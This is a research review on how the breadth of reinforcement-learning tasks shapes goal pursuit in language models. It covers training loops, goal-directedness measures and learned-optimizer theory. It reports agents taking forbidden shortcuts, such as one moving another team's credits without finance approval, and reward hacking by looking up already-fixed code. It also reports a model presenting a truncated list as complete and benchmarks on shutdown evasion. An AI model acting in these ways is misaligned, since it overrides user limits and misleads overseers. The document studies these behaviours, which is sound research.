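# How the breadth of reinforcement learning tasks affects the generality of goal pursuit in language models

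## Training tasks, environments and goal pursuit

Reinforcement learning trains a system by giving its actions numerical scores and adjusting it so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more frequent. Developers apply it to large language models after pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text from a very large corpus. The tasks they use vary widely. OpenAI's o1, which started the current wave of such training, learned from mathematics and coding problems whose answers a program could check. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI laboratories and start-ups that build training environments for a report by the research organisation Epoch AI. They found that developers have added simulated websites, spreadsheets and customer databases since o1, and that a small industry now builds them.

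Training on a wider range of tasks can teach a model to do more things. Whether it also makes the model persist after setbacks in unfamiliar domains is a separate question, as is what goal the model pursues when it persists. Most experiments have measured only what the model can do.

### The training loop

In each round, the training software draws a task from the collection and the model attempts it several times. The attempts differ because the model picks its words partly at random. A grader (a program, another model or a person) gives each attempt a score, called the reward. The algorithm then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to make attempts that scored above the average for that task more likely and those that scored below it less likely.

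The quantity that this procedure tries to maximise is the expected reward:

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\;\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[R(x,\tau)\big]$$

In the formula, $\theta$ is the model's weights, and $\pi_\theta$ is the model viewed as a rule for choosing what to do next. The task distribution $D$ specifies the tasks and how often each one comes up, and breadth is a property only of $D$. A task drawn from $D$ is written $x$, an attempt at it is $\tau$, and the grader's score for that attempt is $R(x,\tau)$.

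A widely used algorithm for the update is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, used it to train R1-Zero, a reasoning model that learned by reinforcement without imitating human solutions first. For $G$ attempts at one task with rewards $r_1,\dots,r_G$, attempt $i$ receives the advantage

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

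The update raises or lowers the probability of every token (a word or part of one) in attempt $i$ according to the sign and size of $A_i$. Clipping limits how much the training objective can increase from changing a token's probability in one update, and a penalty keeps the model close to a reference copy of itself.

Suppose a model makes eight attempts to repair a program and two of them pass the tests. The rewards are two ones and six zeros, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.433. Each success gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433, or about +1.73, and each failure gets about −0.58. If seven of the eight had passed, each success would have gotten only about +0.38 and the one failure about −2.65. A rare success therefore changes the model much more than a routine one, because its reward is further above the group's average. Dividing by the standard deviation also enlarges advantages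 most on tasks where scores vary least, a bias that the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out.

When all eight attempts at a task pass, or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task. Developers therefore try to use tasks that the model can solve only some of the time. Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes a filter that discards groups in which every attempt had the same outcome. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts.

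Attempts at booking a flight are compared only with each other, not with attempts at a proof, but updates from both tasks change the same weights. Whether training on proofs changes behaviour on an airline's website depends on how much of the model's internal processing the two tasks share, which the formulas don't determine. The scale of training doesn't determine this either, although scale has increased. Each step of R1-Zero's training used 16 attempts at each of 32 questions, while each step for the *MiMo-V2.6* models used 16 attempts at each of 1,568 prompts from coding, general, visual and security tasks.

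### Environments, tasks and graders

An environment consists of the actions a model can take and the surroundings that determine what those actions do. A task sets an objective within an environment and comes with a grader. Barber and Denain distinguish the two this way, and add that usage in the field is loose. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) formally defines an environment as a partially observable Markov decision process, which consists of hidden states, actions, probabilities for how each action changes the state, a reward function, a rule for what the model observes, and a discount on later rewards. "Partially observable" means, for instance, that the model sees a web page but not the database behind it. This definition follows an older convention that puts the reward inside the environment. Attaching the grader to the task is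 more convenient for studying breadth, because one simulated spreadsheet program can then host hundreds of tasks and still count as one environment.

A competition mathematics problem is one of the simplest kinds of task. In one example from DeepSeek-AI, R1-Zero has to find the sum of the real solutions of $\sqrt{a-\sqrt{a+x}}=x$ when $a>1$. The model writes out its reasoning and gives a final answer in a specified format, and a rule compares that answer with the correct one. Nothing outside the model's own text changes. This is a one-step decision problem in the terms of *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025), because the task ends once the model's single reply to the prompt is scored.

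*Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2026) describes a pipeline that turns existing software projects into code repair tasks. The pipeline plants a bug, keeps it only if the project's tests then fail and pass again when the change is undone, and writes a description of the bug in ordinary language. It withholds the test files that expose the bug, to discourage shortcuts. The model reads files, runs commands and edits code over many steps, and what it sees next depends on what it did before. Its work is graded by running the tests.

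The third case is a simulated office. *EnterpriseBench Corecraft* (Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues, 2026) describes an environment that simulates the customer-support desk of a fictional computer-parts retailer. Surge AI, which employs the researchers and sells such environments, built it. The model uses 23 tools to work with more than 2,500 records of 14 kinds, including orders, warranties and rules about which parts fit together. Some tools change the records, so a return that the model processes early in an attempt shows up in its later searches. A task might ask whether a customer qualifies for a refund, given the purchase date, the return window and the condition of the product. Because many different replies could be acceptable, a language model grades the reply against criteria that experts wrote for the task, and the reward is the share of criteria it meets. The advantage formula treats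 a fractional reward such as 0.6 the same way as a one or a zero.

### Why a million problems can be narrow

Breadth is the number of distinct environments and kinds of task that a distribution covers. It is easy to confuse with the number of problems. The difference becomes plain if one splits the objective by environment:

$$J(\theta)=\sum_e w_e\,J_e(\theta)$$

where $J_e$ is the expected reward in environment $e$ and $w_e$ the share of draws that come from it. The bug-planting pipeline of the Qwen Team yielded about 800,000 tasks. Extending it to a million, or to ten million, would give a more exact picture of the same few terms and leave the others out of the sum. More problems do help in one respect, because a model cannot memorise so many answers. But the constants of the generator remain. The model always has the same kinds of action, success always means that tests pass, and somewhere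 in the files there is always a fault that a small edit will cure. A model can come to rely on every one of these regularities, since no task in training ever punishes it for doing so. A template that fills new coefficients into quadratic equations has the same defect in a purer form. The weights $w_e$ matter too: a list of twenty environments is close to a mathematics course if mathematics supplies 99 per cent of the draws.

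Some evidence fits this picture. In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained small models in one environment at a time. When their 7-billion-parameter model trained on only the easy tasks in WebShop, a simulated online shop, its score on the hard WebShop tasks rose by 60.1 points. When it trained on all of WebShop, its scores in four other environments rose by an average of 4.75 points. Training therefore transferred much better from easy to hard tasks within WebShop than from WebShop to other environments. This evidence is indirect, because the experiment measured only ability and did not increase the number of problems while holding the environment fixed.

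How well a model's training generalizes can also depend on the harness, or scaffold, which is the program that presents tools to the model and returns the results. The Qwen Team found that what a model learned from recorded software engineering runs in one harness carried over only weakly to software engineering in other harnesses. That stage of training used imitation, not reinforcement learning. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes reinforcement learning with a diverse set of harnesses, partly to keep the model from overfitting to any one of them.

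Published counts of environments are therefore a poor measure of breadth. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) reports training in 21 environments at once, across mathematics, code, science, safety, long documents, puzzles and tool use. *Scaling Verifiable Environments for Long-horizon Work Agents* (2026) reports 16,700 environments, but each is a folder of office files with a task attached, and they span 40 professional domains. By the definition used here, Nemotron's 21 environments may well be broader. The models in the second paper also learned by imitating recorded runs.

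Training is open-ended when new tasks keep appearing, usually in response to what the learner can already do. This is separate from breadth, since a fixed list of 21 environments is broad but not open-ended. Open-ended training is older than language-model agents. *FrogNano* (2026) lists GoalGAN, which chose goals that the current policy reached some of the time, and POET, which kept mutating environments while the agents paired with them continued to learn. New tasks can be harder versions of old ones or bring new scenarios, and Li and colleagues treat these as different kinds of growth. The self-play method in *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025) shows why. It plants bugs in a codebase for a solver agent to repair, gives the solver a reward of +1 if all tests pass and −1 otherwise, and turns failed repairs into further bugs. This process might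 never run out of tasks, but every task is a bug in a repository.

### Ability, persistence and goal

An agent whose reinforcement learning consisted entirely of fixing code might fail when a user asks it to book the cheapest refundable flight from Lisbon to Oslo that lands before noon. It may fail because it lacks the ability, for example if it misreads the fare rules or can't operate the site's calendar.

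An agent may also have the skill to complete a task but stop too early. For example, an agent looking for a flight may report that none exists after its first search returns nothing, then find one as soon as the user tells it to keep looking. This agent lacked persistence, the tendency to continue, retry or find another route after a setback.

An agent trained to make failing software tests pass may persist at the wrong goal when asked to book a flight. The nearest equivalent to a passing test on an airline's website is a confirmation page, so the agent might change the date, then the fare class, then the airport until a booking goes through, leaving the user with a non-refundable ticket they didn't want. Getting the test to pass is a proxy goal, which earned the same reward as the intended goal in training but leads to different behavior elsewhere. Competent pursuit of a proxy goal in unfamiliar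 situations is called goal misgeneralization. It differs from reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by exploiting a flaw in the grader, for instance by looking up later versions of a repository in which the bug is already fixed. Goal misgeneralization can occur even when every reward in training is correct.

The training loop affects all of this only through the score. An attempt that fails twice and then succeeds receives the same positive advantage on every token, including those in the retries, so the update encourages retrying to the extent that retrying raises the score on the training tasks. *FC-SWE* (Liufu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) trains recovery more directly by restoring the repository after a failed repair and giving the model the failed patch and the test feedback as the starting point for another attempt.

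Outcomes alone often do not reveal why a model failed. Mehta and colleagues report a case in which GPT-5.2, an earlier OpenAI model, had to find every November order for a product. The search tool returned at most ten records, and the model had set the limit parameter itself. It received exactly ten, reaching back only to 18 November, and reported them as the complete list. Mehta and colleagues classify this failure under "persistence and contextual understanding", which covers two explanations. The model may not have inferred that the list was cut short, or it may have had what it needed to infer this and stopped anyway. The pass rate is the same in both cases. Most experiments on task breadth report pass rates, which are weak evidence about goals because they combine ability with however much persistence the tasks demanded. Researchers have proposed formal measures of goal-directedness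 partly to capture what pass rates miss.

The main question about breadth is whether a model needs varied training environments to pursue goals in any domain. Pre-training already covers air travel, tax law and cookery, so narrow reinforcement learning might only have to instil a general habit of working towards an objective, which the model could then apply using its existing knowledge. DeepSeek-AI attribute R1-Zero's weak writing and open-domain question answering to its narrow training on reasoning tasks, but this is again a finding about ability, not goal pursuit. A more specific question is how far persistence transfers between domains, such as whether an agent that has learned to rerun failing tests will also try a second airline when the first has no suitable flight. If variety does matter, people cannot keep supplying it by hand at the $200 to $2,000 per task that Barber and Denain's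 interviewees mostly quoted. It would then be important to know whether tasks generated by models add new kinds of situations or only many more problems from one more generator.

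## How goal pursuit is measured

Two agents that each book the right flight in 60 of 100 attempts may differ in how much of their ability they use. One may use all of it and still misread some fare rules, while the other may read the rules perfectly but often give up after the first page of results. To tell them apart, an evaluator has to estimate how often each agent would have succeeded if it had used its full ability.

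### Comparing performance with ability

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, turned this comparison into a score. They define goal-directedness (GD) as a model's propensity to use its resources and capabilities towards a given goal, and they calculate it as

$$\mathrm{GD}=\frac{\bar R_{\text{model}}-\bar R_{\text{random}}}{\bar R_{\text{full}}-\bar R_{\text{random}}}$$

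Each $\bar R$ is an expected total reward on the task. The model earns $\bar R_{\text{model}}$, an agent that acts at random earns $\bar R_{\text{random}}$, and $\bar R_{\text{full}}$ is the most that an agent with the model's capabilities could earn. A model that earns $\bar R_{\text{full}}$ scores 1, even if its capabilities are too weak to solve the task, and a model that does no better than chance scores 0.

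Nobody can observe a model's maximum performance directly, so Everitt and colleagues estimate it from simpler tasks. In one of their main tasks, set in a text-based world of blocks, the model must build the tallest possible tower from two of the three to five blocks available, each 5 to 10 cm high. The model can measure the blocks any number of times, but each reading has a random error with a standard deviation of a tenth of the block's height. In a separate task, the model only has to estimate the height of one block, and the researchers record its errors. A simulation then takes the blocks from a real tower-building run, adds one of the recorded errors to each true height, and picks the two blocks with the greatest resulting heights.

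The average true height over 10,000 such simulations estimates how tall the model's towers would be if it measured as carefully during the larger task as it does when it only has to measure. The baseline is the average height of random pairs of blocks. If random pairs averaged 15 cm, the simulated towers 17 cm and the model's own towers 16.5 cm, the model's score would be (16.5 − 15)/(17 − 15), or 0.75.

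Three other tasks use the same method. In the first, the model knows the heights and has to divide the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height, which tests how many arrangements it considers. In the second, the model builds those towers move by move, while the environment sometimes replaces its move with a random one or inserts a distracting passage from Wikipedia. In the third, the model is again not told the heights, so it has to measure, plan and build.

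The researchers tested eight models in March and April 2025, and most did not fully use their abilities. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. Every model took fewer readings per block when measuring was the first step of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably measure again, and then started building without doing so. Because long conversations can degrade a model's work, the researchers also gave the Gemini models the subtasks one at a time in a single conversation. The models generally did better this way than on the undivided task, so conversation length does not fully explain the shortfall.

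GD scores also differed from task success. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o were almost perfect at building a prescribed arrangement in isolation, but they did no better than the other models when they had to plan the arrangement first, which lowered their GD.

The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks. Except for the Gemini models, they also ranked similarly on a direct test of persistence, in which a tower of 15 blocks collapses partway through and the model can rebuild it or give up. Everitt and colleagues take this consistency as a sign that goal-directedness is a property of the model and partly independent of the task. If so, training might raise it in general. But every task took place in the same world of blocks, and Everitt and colleagues would ideally want hundreds of tasks across tens of domains before treating the trait as established.

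The measure also assumes that models try hard on the small tasks. A model that took only one reading on every task would be rated as having low ability and as using all of it. Training that made a model more diligent only on the small tasks would lower its GD, which matters when comparing two training runs. The published scores also exclude reasoning models, which often made up the environment's replies, so they provide little evidence about how the current style of reinforcement learning affects goal-directedness.

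### Scoring any candidate goal

GD covers only the goal stated in the prompt. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, proposed a measure that works for any goal that one can write as a utility function, a rule that assigns a number to each outcome. It follows the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that people may ascribe a goal to a system when doing so helps them predict its behaviour. In environments where the agent observes the full state, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) is

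$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi)=\max_{\beta}\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t\Big(\log\pi_\beta(a_t\mid s_t)-\log\tfrac{1}{|A|}\Big)\Big]$$

where $a_t$ is the action that the agent takes in state $s_t$ and $|A|$ is the number of actions available. The policy $\pi_\beta$ describes an imaginary agent that favours actions with higher expected utility and is otherwise as random as possible, with $\beta$ setting the strength of the preference. The calculation finds the $\beta$ that best predicts the real agent's actions and subtracts the accuracy of blind guessing. A mouse that can go left or right and heads towards a piece of cheese 80 per cent of the time scores 0.19. A mouse that always heads towards it scores 0.69, the maximum for a single choice between two actions.

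Everitt worked on both measures. He and his colleagues on the later one object that approaches like MEG do not separate goal-directedness from capability. For example, a mouse with a poor sense of smell would get a low score however hard it searched. Language models raise further difficulties. The evaluator needs to run different policies in the environment, and the computation may be intractable if the environment is large. The choice of outcomes also matters, because any deterministic model is maximally goal-directed towards producing exactly the text it produces. Finally, two goals that predict the same actions in the test environment receive the same score, so distinguishing a proxy goal from the intended one would require tests in which they predict different actions.

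### Looking inside the model

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen et al., 2026) combined behavioural tests with an examination of a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing text. In the tests, GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model with public weights, had to move to a goal square on fully visible grids. The model chose optimal moves less often as the grids got larger and had more walls. Rotating or mirroring a grid made no statistically significant difference, which suggests that the model was responding to the task and not to incidental features of the layout.

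In some grids, a locked door blocked the way and the model needed a key to open it. The model fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. The researchers then removed the door, so the key had no use. The model still picked up the key in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its non-optimal moves took it towards the key. In a third set of grids, two equally short paths led to the goal and a useless key lay on one of them. The model collected that key in 67.3 per cent of runs, whereas an agent indifferent to it might have done so in about half.

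The model was drawn to useless keys, although nothing in these tasks rewarded collecting them. Arghal and colleagues conjecture that it learned to associate keys with progress in games during its earlier training. The attraction barely showed in success rates, because the model reached the goal in 98.9 per cent of runs on the grids without a door.

To investigate failures, the researchers trained a probe, a small neural network, to predict from the model's activations what the model represents at each square. The probe classified about 70 per cent of squares correctly and placed the agent and the goal within two squares of their true positions on average. The researchers then checked whether moves that were wrong on the real grid would have been right on the grid decoded by the probe. On average, 57.9 per cent were, so many failures may have come from the model's inaccurate map of the grid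 rather than a failure to pursue the goal.

That percentage is hard to interpret without a chance baseline. Two of the four moves can be optimal at once, so some wrong moves will fit a blurred map by luck. It is also unclear whether the model acts on the map that the probe decodes. Replacing the activations at a single layer did not change the model's choices, and replacing them at all layers changed those choices only when done at certain positions in the text.

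### When the permitted route is blocked

Users sometimes limit what an agent may do to finish a task. *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) measured how often agents break such limits. Each of its seven tasks gives an agent a job in a computer terminal, an official procedure for doing it and a shortcut. In one task, a team is about to run out of cloud-computing credits. The agent can scale down services or request an extension. It also has a tool that moves credits from another team, but using it requires the finance department's approval.

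The researchers made eight variants of each task and ran ten models three times on each variant, for a total of 1,680 runs. Programs checked the final state of the environment to determine separately whether the agent had finished the task and whether it had taken the shortcut. After two manual corrections, the count was 86 shortcuts, or 5.1 per cent of runs. The variants changed one condition at a time:

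| Change to the task | Compared with | Change in shortcut rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Official route blocked | Baseline | +15.7 |
| Shortcut permitted | Baseline | +6.2 |
| Policy worded vaguely | Baseline | +4.8 |
| Stakes described as critical | Baseline | 0.0 |
| Existential language added | Critical stakes | −0.5 |
| Permitted shortcut made useless | Permitted and useful shortcut | −7.6 |

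Blocking the official route raised the number of runs in which agents took the shortcut from 4 in 210 to 37 in 210. Calling the task critical had no such effect. Agents therefore sometimes pursue a task against instructions, most often when they have no permitted way to finish.

Most of the shortcuts followed a setback. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues had three language models code the transcripts of all 86 cases and, after a further model-assisted review, judged that 83 were shortcuts directed at the task. In 74 of those 83, the agent had tried the official route first, and in 69 it had opened the policy or a similar document before acting. The agents persisted by finding another route, but usually one the user had ruled out. Differences in the table imply that 18 of the 86 cases came from the two variants that permitted shortcuts.

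In two runs of the credits task, both agents tried the official steps and were left 500 credits short. GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and stopped. GLM-5.1, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, moved the credits from another team and noted that the finance department would reconcile the transfer later. A grader that checked only whether the shortfall was gone would reward GLM-5.1. If Everitt and colleagues' formula used that reward, it would count GPT-5.5's restraint as unused ability. A high GD score is therefore ambiguous unless the reward also reflects the user's limits.

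The causes of this behaviour remain unclear. Agents used a permitted shortcut much less when it no longer helped, so they were not just running any available command. But a preference for useful shortcuts could come from training that rewarded finished tasks regardless of the means, from misjudging how binding the policy was, or from examples of people cutting corners in the pre-training text. Unclear rules account for part of it. In a small follow-up on three tasks with the official route blocked, two Gemini models took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs. A reminder of the policy, an explicit boundary in the prompt, and an accepted way to report that the task was blocked each cut this to 4 of 18.

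Those two Gemini models also produced 57 of the 86 cases in the main experiment, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 produced none. The models differ in size, data and many aspects of training, so these gaps cannot be attributed to the breadth of their reinforcement learning.

### An experiment that would isolate breadth

To isolate the effect of breadth, researchers could train several copies of one base model with the same algorithm, harness and amount of computation. One copy would train only on code repair, another in perhaps five environments and another in twenty. The researchers would then test all the copies and the original model in environments that none of them had seen.

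The design needs several narrow copies, each trained in a different environment, and ideally repeated runs of each. If the only narrow copy were trained on code repair and gave up more easily than the broad one, the reason might be something about code rather than the narrowness of its training. The task collections should also be the same size and similar in difficulty. Otherwise one copy might get more tasks that are too easy or too hard to learn from.

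If every copy of the model trains with the same amount of computation, a copy that trains evenly across twenty environments gets only a twentieth of its practice in each. A weak result for this broad copy might then mean only that it had not finished learning. Saving the models at regular intervals would also make it possible to compare copies that have reached the same success rate on their own training tasks.

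The tests would first measure component abilities in each held-out environment, then use the larger tasks needed to calculate GD. They would include a setback such as the collapsing tower, versions of the tasks with the official route open and blocked, and useless objects that resemble goals. If the narrow copies had less ability than the broad one but used it just as fully, varied training would seem to affect competence but not the general tendency to pursue a goal. If they used it less fully outside their own environment, variety would affect that tendency too. If the broad copy persisted more after setbacks but also took more forbidden shortcuts, this would suggest that variety had strengthened persistence without teaching the model to respect limits.

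Shortcuts are rare, so researchers would need many test runs. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in the shortcut rate from 5 to 10 per cent, at the usual 5 per cent significance level, they would need about 430 independent runs of each copy. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues ran each model 168 times. Repeated runs of the same seven tasks are also not fully independent, so adding new tasks would help more than repeating the same ones.

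Nobody appears to have published a study that varies the breadth of reinforcement learning tasks and applies any of these measures. Five searches of the preprint server arXiv found none, but they did not cover forums or the wider web.

Several studies vary the training tasks but measure only performance. They include the single-environment experiments by Xi and colleagues and *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026), which compares how training in different domains affects performance elsewhere. *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers* (2026) is more relevant because it compares a broad mixture of tasks with narrower ones. A 30-billion-parameter Qwen model scored slightly higher on average after training on the broad mixture than after training on a mixture of short tasks or one of synthetic tasks. Training on any of the mixtures made the model submit answers more reliably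 instead of looping forever, but this could reflect better use of the harness as easily as a stronger tendency to finish.

Other studies measure tendencies but vary something other than breadth. *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* (2026) compares versions of Qwen3 given different kinds of post-training. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) examines whether a model switches to another action after its own failure. In a preliminary look at four public checkpoints, or saved versions, of OLMo-3-7B, it finds that post-training made switching more likely. The researchers did not run reinforcement learning on the model because it could not yet play whole games reliably. A breadth experiment would likewise need a base model strong enough to attempt the tests.

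The closest study is *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson, 2026), which tracked the reasoning version of OLMo-3-7B through post-training. It tested 16 checkpoints on the same 76 prompts from InstrumentalEval, a benchmark of written scenarios about behaviour such as evading shutdown or hiding unwanted actions. GPT-4o judged whether each response expressed this kind of reasoning. The rate was 25.0 per cent after the model had learned from example answers, 46.1 per cent about 200 steps into reinforcement learning, and 11.8 per cent at the end.

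GPT-4o judged text rather than actions, and its judgements are uncertain. At the peak, a second judge agreed with it on only 55 per cent of responses. Responses were also capped at 1,024 tokens, so if later checkpoints reasoned at greater length, more of the answers being judged would have been unfinished. Still, the rise and fall suggests that any comparison of broad and narrow training could give opposite results after 200 steps and at the end of training.

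## Why varied tasks might produce a general goal-pursuing procedure

Nobody appears to have measured how task breadth affects goal pursuit, but there is a theoretical reason to expect an effect. The easiest way for a model to learn many different tasks might be to learn one procedure that works towards whatever goal it is given.

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) makes an influential form of this argument. It defines an optimizer as a system that searches through possible outputs or plans for those that score well on an objective represented inside the system. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle but is not an optimizer, because its designer did the searching. A training algorithm is an optimizer because it searches through settings of a model's weights. The paper asks when training would produce a model that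 also searches. A model can play tic-tac-toe perfectly by following a few simple rules, without searching. Chess and Go have so many positions that the best programs of the time searched through possible moves during play.

### The cost of storing a routine for each task

Part of the argument is that training tends to favour simple models, meaning roughly those with a short description. If a model stores a separate routine for every task, its description grows with each one, while a search procedure stays about the same length and requires only a specification of what to look for.

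The following figures are illustrative and do not come from Hubinger and colleagues. Suppose that each separate routine takes 1,000 bits to store. A general procedure takes 50,000 bits, plus 100 bits to specify the goal of each task. For $n$ tasks, the general procedure is cheaper when

$$50{,}000+100\,n<1{,}000\,n$$

which holds once $n$ exceeds 50,000/900, or about 55.6. With 20 tasks, separate routines need 20,000 bits and the general procedure 52,000. The two break even at about 56 tasks, and at 1,000 tasks the general procedure needs 150,000 bits against a million.

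The number of tasks needed before the general procedure saves bits depends heavily on how much the routines overlap. If each new routine could reuse parts of the old ones and took only 300 bits, the general procedure would not save bits until there were 250 tasks. If reuse brought each new routine below 100 bits, it would never save any. So $n$ has to count only tasks that need different routines, which means that a million planted bugs that the same debugging routine can fix count as one task.

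Task difficulty might partly substitute for breadth, however. Hubinger and colleagues describe a model that has to output a path through one long, complicated maze. A list of every turn would be long, while a method for solving any maze is fairly short. If training favours short descriptions strongly enough, that single maze could produce a general maze solver. In the illustrative figures, this happens when one routine needs more than 50,100 bits. A software task that takes hundreds of steps may be more like the long maze than like tic-tac-toe.

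Hubinger and colleagues also consider how training divides its effort. They measure optimization in bits, where each bit halves the set of policies still under consideration. An environment has $N$ instances, and each needs a completely different policy. Training has $P$ bits to spend. It can spend them on tuning the model for each instance, or on building a model that does $x$ bits of searching for itself whenever it meets an instance. If building such a model costs $f(x)$, the best choice is

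$$x^*=\arg\max_x\;\frac{P-f(x)}{N}+x$$

The first term shrinks as $N$ grows because the tuning has to cover more instances. The second does not, because the model applies its full search to each instance. Suppose $P$ is 10,000 and $f(x)$ is $x^2$. Then the best $x$ is $N/2$, as long as the budget allows. With 10 instances, each gets 997.5 bits of tuning and 5 of searching. With 100 instances, each gets 75 bits of tuning and 50 of searching. With 200, the whole budget goes into building the search.

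Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model. It assumes that instances share nothing and that a search procedure takes the same amount of training to build however varied the instances are. They also give two reasons why training might not find such a procedure. The first is that searching takes computation every time the model runs, so a limit on running time favours ready-made rules of thumb. This limit is looser for reasoning models, which write out long intermediate steps before answering. The second is that training usually changes a model in small steps, so it may never assemble a whole search procedure if half of one earns no more reward than none.

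### Where memorizing gives way to a general method

Researchers have tested the trade-off in small models, where they can set the number of tasks exactly. Most of these experiments study in-context learning, in which a model works out a rule from examples in its input without changing its weights.

In *General-Purpose In-Context Learning by Meta-Learning Transformers*, Kirsch, Harrison and colleagues (2022) made thousands of tasks from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digit images. For each task, they scrambled the pixels with a random linear transformation and shuffled which label went with which digit. The model saw a series of labelled images from one task and had to label the next image. They varied the number of tasks used in training.

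When trained on few tasks, the model memorized them all and gained nothing from the examples in its input. With more tasks, it used the examples to recognize which training task it was facing, which did not help on new tasks. With at least 8,192 tasks and a large enough model, it learned new tasks from their examples. Although trained only on digits, it could also learn from other kinds of images. Given 99 labelled pictures of clothing, it labelled the next one correctly 62 per cent of the time, compared with 51 per cent for a network trained on the same examples by ordinary gradient descent. Its accuracy was only 19 per cent on small colour photographs in ten categories.

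In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) used tasks simple enough that they could calculate the best possible answers. Each task was a hidden list of eight numbers. The model saw up to 16 examples, each with eight inputs and one output. The output was the sum of the inputs weighted by the hidden numbers, plus some noise. The researchers compared the model's predictions with those of two ideal methods. The memorizing method assumes that the hidden list is one of those used in training. The general method, ridge regression, estimates the list from the examples and also works for lists not used in training.

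The model's performance moved gradually from that of the memorizing method towards that of ridge regression as the number of tasks increased. To find a threshold, Raventós and colleagues gave the model more examples of each task and checked how its predictions changed. With up to about 16,000 tasks, more examples moved the predictions closer to the memorizing method's. From about 33,000 tasks, more examples moved them closer to ridge regression's, even though memorizing would have given a lower training error. A smaller model's threshold was between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks. Longer hidden lists raised the threshold roughly in proportion to their length, and weight decay, a penalty on large weights, lowered it.

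These results fit the storage argument, but they don't establish that storage cost is the cause. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, examined the cause more directly. They modelled a network's predictions as a weighted average of a memorizing and a general method. The logarithm of the odds in favour of memorizing, after $t$ training steps on $n$ tasks, is

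$$\eta(t,n)=\gamma\,t^{\,1-\alpha}\,\Delta L(n)-\Delta C(n)$$

Here $\Delta L$ is how much lower the memorizing method's error is on the training tasks, and $\Delta C$ is how much more complex that method is. The researchers estimated $\Delta C$ by compressing the code and data the method needs. They fitted only three constants, one of them inside $\Delta C$, to the outputs of trained networks. In three kinds of task, including the regression problems, the predicted weight on memorizing correlated at 0.98 or higher with the networks' measured closeness to the memorizing method.

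The formula also describes what happens during training. At first the complexity term dominates and the network uses the general method. Evidence for memorizing accumulates with every step, so the network may eventually switch to memorizing. The time before this switch grows faster than linearly with the number of tasks. Wurgaft and colleagues saw a slow drift towards memorizing even with many tasks, so they dispute Raventós and colleagues' claim that further training above the threshold only makes a network more general. *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026) derives a related pattern in a simplified model, in which error on new tasks rises during training when there are few tasks and falls throughout when there are many.

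Wider networks memorized more in Wurgaft and colleagues' experiments, apparently because complexity constrained them less. This weakens the storage argument as applied to large language models, which have ample room for separate routines. Size can also help a network generalize, since Kirsch and colleagues' networks learned the general method only when they were large enough.

Whether a network memorizes its tasks or learns a general method also depends on how quickly it learns each. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, trained a two-layer network to continue sequences of ten symbols, each generated by one of a fixed set of rules governing which symbol tends to follow which. With fewer than about 94 rules, the network memorized them. With more, it first learned to count which symbols had followed the current one earlier in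 the sequence, a method that works for any rule. When the researchers slowed learning only in the circuit behind this method, the threshold roughly doubled. When they sped up memorization by telling the network which rule was in use, the threshold rose tenfold. Slowing the circuit's learning didn't change the network's size or structure, so storage capacity cannot explain the doubling.

Gibson and colleagues estimate a second threshold at about 7,000 rules, which does seem to depend on storage. Between 94 and 7,000 rules, the network generalized at first but, with enough training, switched to memorizing. Above 7,000, it kept the general method, apparently because it could not encode the rules reliably. The number of tasks can therefore affect both whether a network finds the general method and whether it keeps it.

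All the tasks in these experiments came from one template, like quadratic equations with different coefficients, so the thresholds cannot be read as numbers of environments. *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (2025) comes closer to testing breadth, because it varies both the number of tasks and the angle over which they spread. A model trained on many similar tasks handled new tasks within the training range but failed outside it. Wider generalization began when the training tasks spread over an angle of about 120 degrees, and adding layers did not change that threshold. *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (2026) gives a possible reason why variety would help. A model first learns the structure that tasks share, and then learns what is distinctive about each one much faster.

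*Context and Diversity Matter* (2025) compared five models that learned to predict how environments respond to actions. The training environments varied, but each model learned from the same amount of data, 128,000 recorded runs of 200 steps. Models trained on one or four environments did not learn to predict unfamiliar ones from context. The four-environment model did better on unfamiliar environments early in training than at the end, another case of memorization replacing a general method.

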